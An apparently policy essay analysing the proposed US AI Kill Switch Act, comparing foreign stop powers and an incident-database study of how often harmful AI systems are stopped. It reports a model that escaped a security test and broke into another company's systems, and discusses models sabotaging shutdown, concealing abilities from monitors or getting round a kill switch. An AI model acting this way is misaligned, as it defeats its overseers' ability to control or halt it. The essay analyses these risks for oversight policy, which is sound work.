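Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. Rozen (2026) reported in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* that the bill came days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped a security test and broken into Hugging Face's systems.

The text that Lieu published, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), applies to a company that meets three conditions:

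- It operates an AI system, or a product containing one, that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at market prices for cloud computing.
- It offers the system to others through an API, a hosted service or something similar.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year. As written, they cover the largest model providers but not the manufacturer or anyone who runs an open-weight model only for their own use.

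A covered company would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access and shut the whole system down. It would also have to be able to suspend a single account, user or "use pattern". The bill doesn't define "use pattern", but the term could presumably cover every agent that is changing suppliers' bank details, whichever customers those agents belong to. The company or the Secretary could identify the target as posing a risk of a serious incident, or merely of a violation of law or the company's terms of service, which is a very broad ground for a bill about catastrophes.

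**When the government could give an order.** The Secretary could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Four kinds of event qualify:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage;
- the system concealing an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
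- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

The last two require no actual harm. Read literally, the fourth could include an assistant that pursues the wrong purchasing target. But the Secretary would have to wait until an incident had occurred, even if one was plainly imminent. The definition also excludes events within structured testing, so the Secretary's power to act on an escape like the one that prompted the bill might depend on whether the test had ended when the model got out.

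The order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. When writing the rules for companies, the Secretary must consider requiring graduated measures: slowing the system or limiting access, disabling one of its abilities, suspending it, shutting it down, and moving dependent work to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. But the Secretary only has to consider these things, and the separate section on emergency orders doesn't mention infrastructure. An official issuing an emergency order would therefore have no explicit duty to check which hospitals use a model before ordering it offline.

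Under the bill, a company that received a cutoff order would have to preserve the model and its records, notify operators and users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would then verify this through an audit, an inspection or the system's own data, which is a strength of the bill.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, and the request would count as refused if there was no response. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Penalties could reach $20 million a day for violating the emergency section and $2 million a day for other violations. A company that defied an emergency order for the full seven days, two to ask for reconsideration and five to await a decision, would risk up to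 $140 million.

The bill would give customers a right to notice but not to appeal. If a mistaken order stopped a customer's 1,000 agents for those seven days, the customer would lose 168,000 agent-hours, worth $8.4 million at $50 each, and would have to rely on its provider to object.

The bill has no rule for restoring service. An order has no expiry date, and nobody has to state what the company must fix, who will check the repair or whether access can return in steps. The company can restore service only by persuading the Secretary or winning in court.

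The U.S. House of Representatives lists the bill as H.R. 9917, and Perez reports that it went to a subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), Lieu, who had just become chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted to pass it before the newly elected Congress takes office. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed this bill or any of the later bills to regulate the most advanced models.

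### Stop powers elsewhere

Article 14 of the EU AI Act takes nearly the opposite approach. Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, providers will have to build those systems so that a person overseeing them can interrupt them with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings them to a safe state, which the Act doesn't define. The American bill doesn't require a safe state.

The company using the system has the power to press that button, and no public authority does. Under Article 26, the company must suspend its use of the system if it has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when used as instructed. Perez objects that this leaves the company to judge itself, with little independent means of discovering the risk. Regulators can order a dangerous system off the market, and a recall can include disabling it, but the Act doesn't connect this power to the stop button.

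Perez found binding stop requirements in only seven of the forty instruments surveyed, and only three of the seven concern an AI system that is already running. The table compares those three with the American bill.

| Law | Who can order or carry out a stop | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The person overseeing the system, or the company using it | A risk that the company itself has reason to suspect |
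| South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies |
| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | Developers and providers, or the responsible state agency | A serious incident |
| AI Kill Switch Act (not law) | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident that has already occurred |

South Korea's law has the clearest trigger, but Perez doubts it would work in an emergency because so many officials share the power. Vietnam's law assigns responsibility most completely. None of the forty instruments covers the servers that run an agent's program, so a government would need some other law to make a cloud company turn off a rented machine.

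### What 1,213 incidents show about missing powers

Perez also studied how often anyone stops a harmful AI system, using the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately read reports on 1,400 incidents and answered fixed questions about each: whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and whether anything could have. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213.

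Nothing stopped the system in 972 of them, or 80%. The other 241 ended as follows:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company withdrew it | 76 |
| A government agency ordered it | 58 |
| A court ordered it | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 |
| A built-in technical stop worked | 32 |

The 34 cutoffs by platforms and cloud providers most closely resemble revoking a credential, and they make up under 3% of the incidents.

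In 340 of the 972 incidents where the system wasn't stopped, someone could have stopped it but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but nobody had the means or the authority to make it. Perez attributes 506 of those 632 to missing legal authority and 126 to missing technology. For agentic systems, however, missing technology accounts for 30 of the 35 cases and missing legal authority for only 5. An emergency law alone would therefore have done little in most of these cases, because nobody had built a working stop for an official to order.

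The 80% figure doesn't mean that four in five dangerous systems were out of control. Perez counted a withdrawal as a stop only if it came before the harm was complete, so a car crash that lasted a second counts as "no stop" even if the company grounded its cars the next day. The database also contains only reported incidents, so it probably misses cases such as a bank quietly suspending an agent before any money moves.

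Language models coded the incidents by answering the same questions about each one and giving a written reason for every answer. The models can't add facts that the reports left out, and two models can make the same mistake. The two models agreed on what stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Perez reviewed 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed and found that 5 needed correcting.

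The legal share also depends heavily on Perez's instruction to the models to treat deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap, a rule Claude cited in 331 of the 506 cases. The finding that most harmful systems kept running is much more robust, because the share rose slightly, to 83%, among the incidents on which both models agreed throughout.

The study covers agents like the purchasing assistant least. Only 120 incidents involved agentic systems, many of them vehicles and robots, and just 6 of the 30 technical gaps concerned software agents.

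### The dispute over emergency power

Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act argue that a government facing a dangerous model should not have to improvise. Rep. Ted Lieu's office notes in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models in June. A purpose-written law could have targeted the danger instead of users' nationality. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which backs the bill, adds that companies able to stop their agents will win customers in riskier markets. The office also cites a poll in which 86% of voters wanted developers to have a guaranteed ability to shut their systems down, though this does not show that voters want the government to order shutdowns.

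Critics fear that officials would order cutoffs too readily. *Skynet Panic or Power Grab* (Charles, 2026) warns in its headline of shutdowns "on a Whim". That overstates the case, because the Secretary would have to determine that an incident had occurred, consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and report to Congress. But neither of the officials consulted would have to agree, and the bill gives the company no right to see the evidence. The definition, "loss of control", is so loose that an administration could probably find grounds against a company it disliked. The June directive showed that the government can already take models offline without disclosing a specific finding, so the risk of political use exists with or without the bill.

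Court review may not be enough to correct an error. After a judge blocked the 2010 halt to deepwater drilling, the government withdrew its order and issued another with the same effect. An appeals court found that this didn't violate the judge's ruling, which covered only the original order. Perez reports that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

Another objection is that the power might not work. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) points out that the government would still depend on private companies to carry out its orders, and that future models might get around a switch. The fines and inspections address the first problem. The second is a reason to also place controls at banks and other services, where the model can't alter them.

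On balance, the case for a specific emergency power is strong, because the alternative is to stretch laws meant for something else. But the bill as written gives too little protection to anyone a mistaken order would hurt.

### Safeguards against misuse

The proposals on both sides contain safeguards that could fill many of the gaps.

| Safeguard | AI Kill Switch Act | Perez, for government orders | Zhang and Xu, for platforms |
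|---|---|---|---|
| Written grounds | A report to Congress, with no deadline | Reasons in every order | Logged technical reasons for each refusal |
| Time limit | None | The order expires unless the agency shows again that it is necessary | Emergency suspensions last a limited time |
| Review | Reconsideration within days, then a court | Prompt review for everyone affected | Notice, a chance to fix the fault, and an appeal |
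| Return to service | None | The order sets the conditions and who certifies them | The agent can apply for certification again |

Time limits are compatible with the principle that an agent should return only on evidence that it is safe, if the limit applies to the order and not to the suspension. When a government order lapses, the company regains the right to decide whether to restore the agent, but it should keep the agent suspended until the agent has passed its checks.

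As a further safeguard, permanent revocation and restoration should need approval from two people. Blycha and colleagues propose separate approvals for some of an agent's own actions, such as a military strike that both a commander and a legal officer must allow. One person should be able to suspend an agent alone, because waiting for a second approval would be dangerous. For the 1,000 agents in the earlier examples, a 15-minute wait would allow 150,000 more actions.

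A service also has to confirm that an order is genuine. Perez warns that an attacker could take control of a system that obeys any plausible request to stop. For example, a criminal who impersonated the manufacturer's security team could halt the company's purchasing.

The manufacturer could put these ideas into practice with a few rules of its own:

- The person on duty can suspend any agent immediately, and records the reason within ten minutes.
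- A second person reviews the suspension within four hours. If nobody is available, the agent stays suspended and the decision passes to the next manager on a written list.
- Nobody restores an agent that they built or whose results count towards their bonus.
- Suppliers may block the assistant at once, but their contracts require them to give the evidence within a day and to apply the same limits to their own agents.
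- Every order to a supplier or bank carries a digital signature, and the recipient calls a known number if the signature fails.
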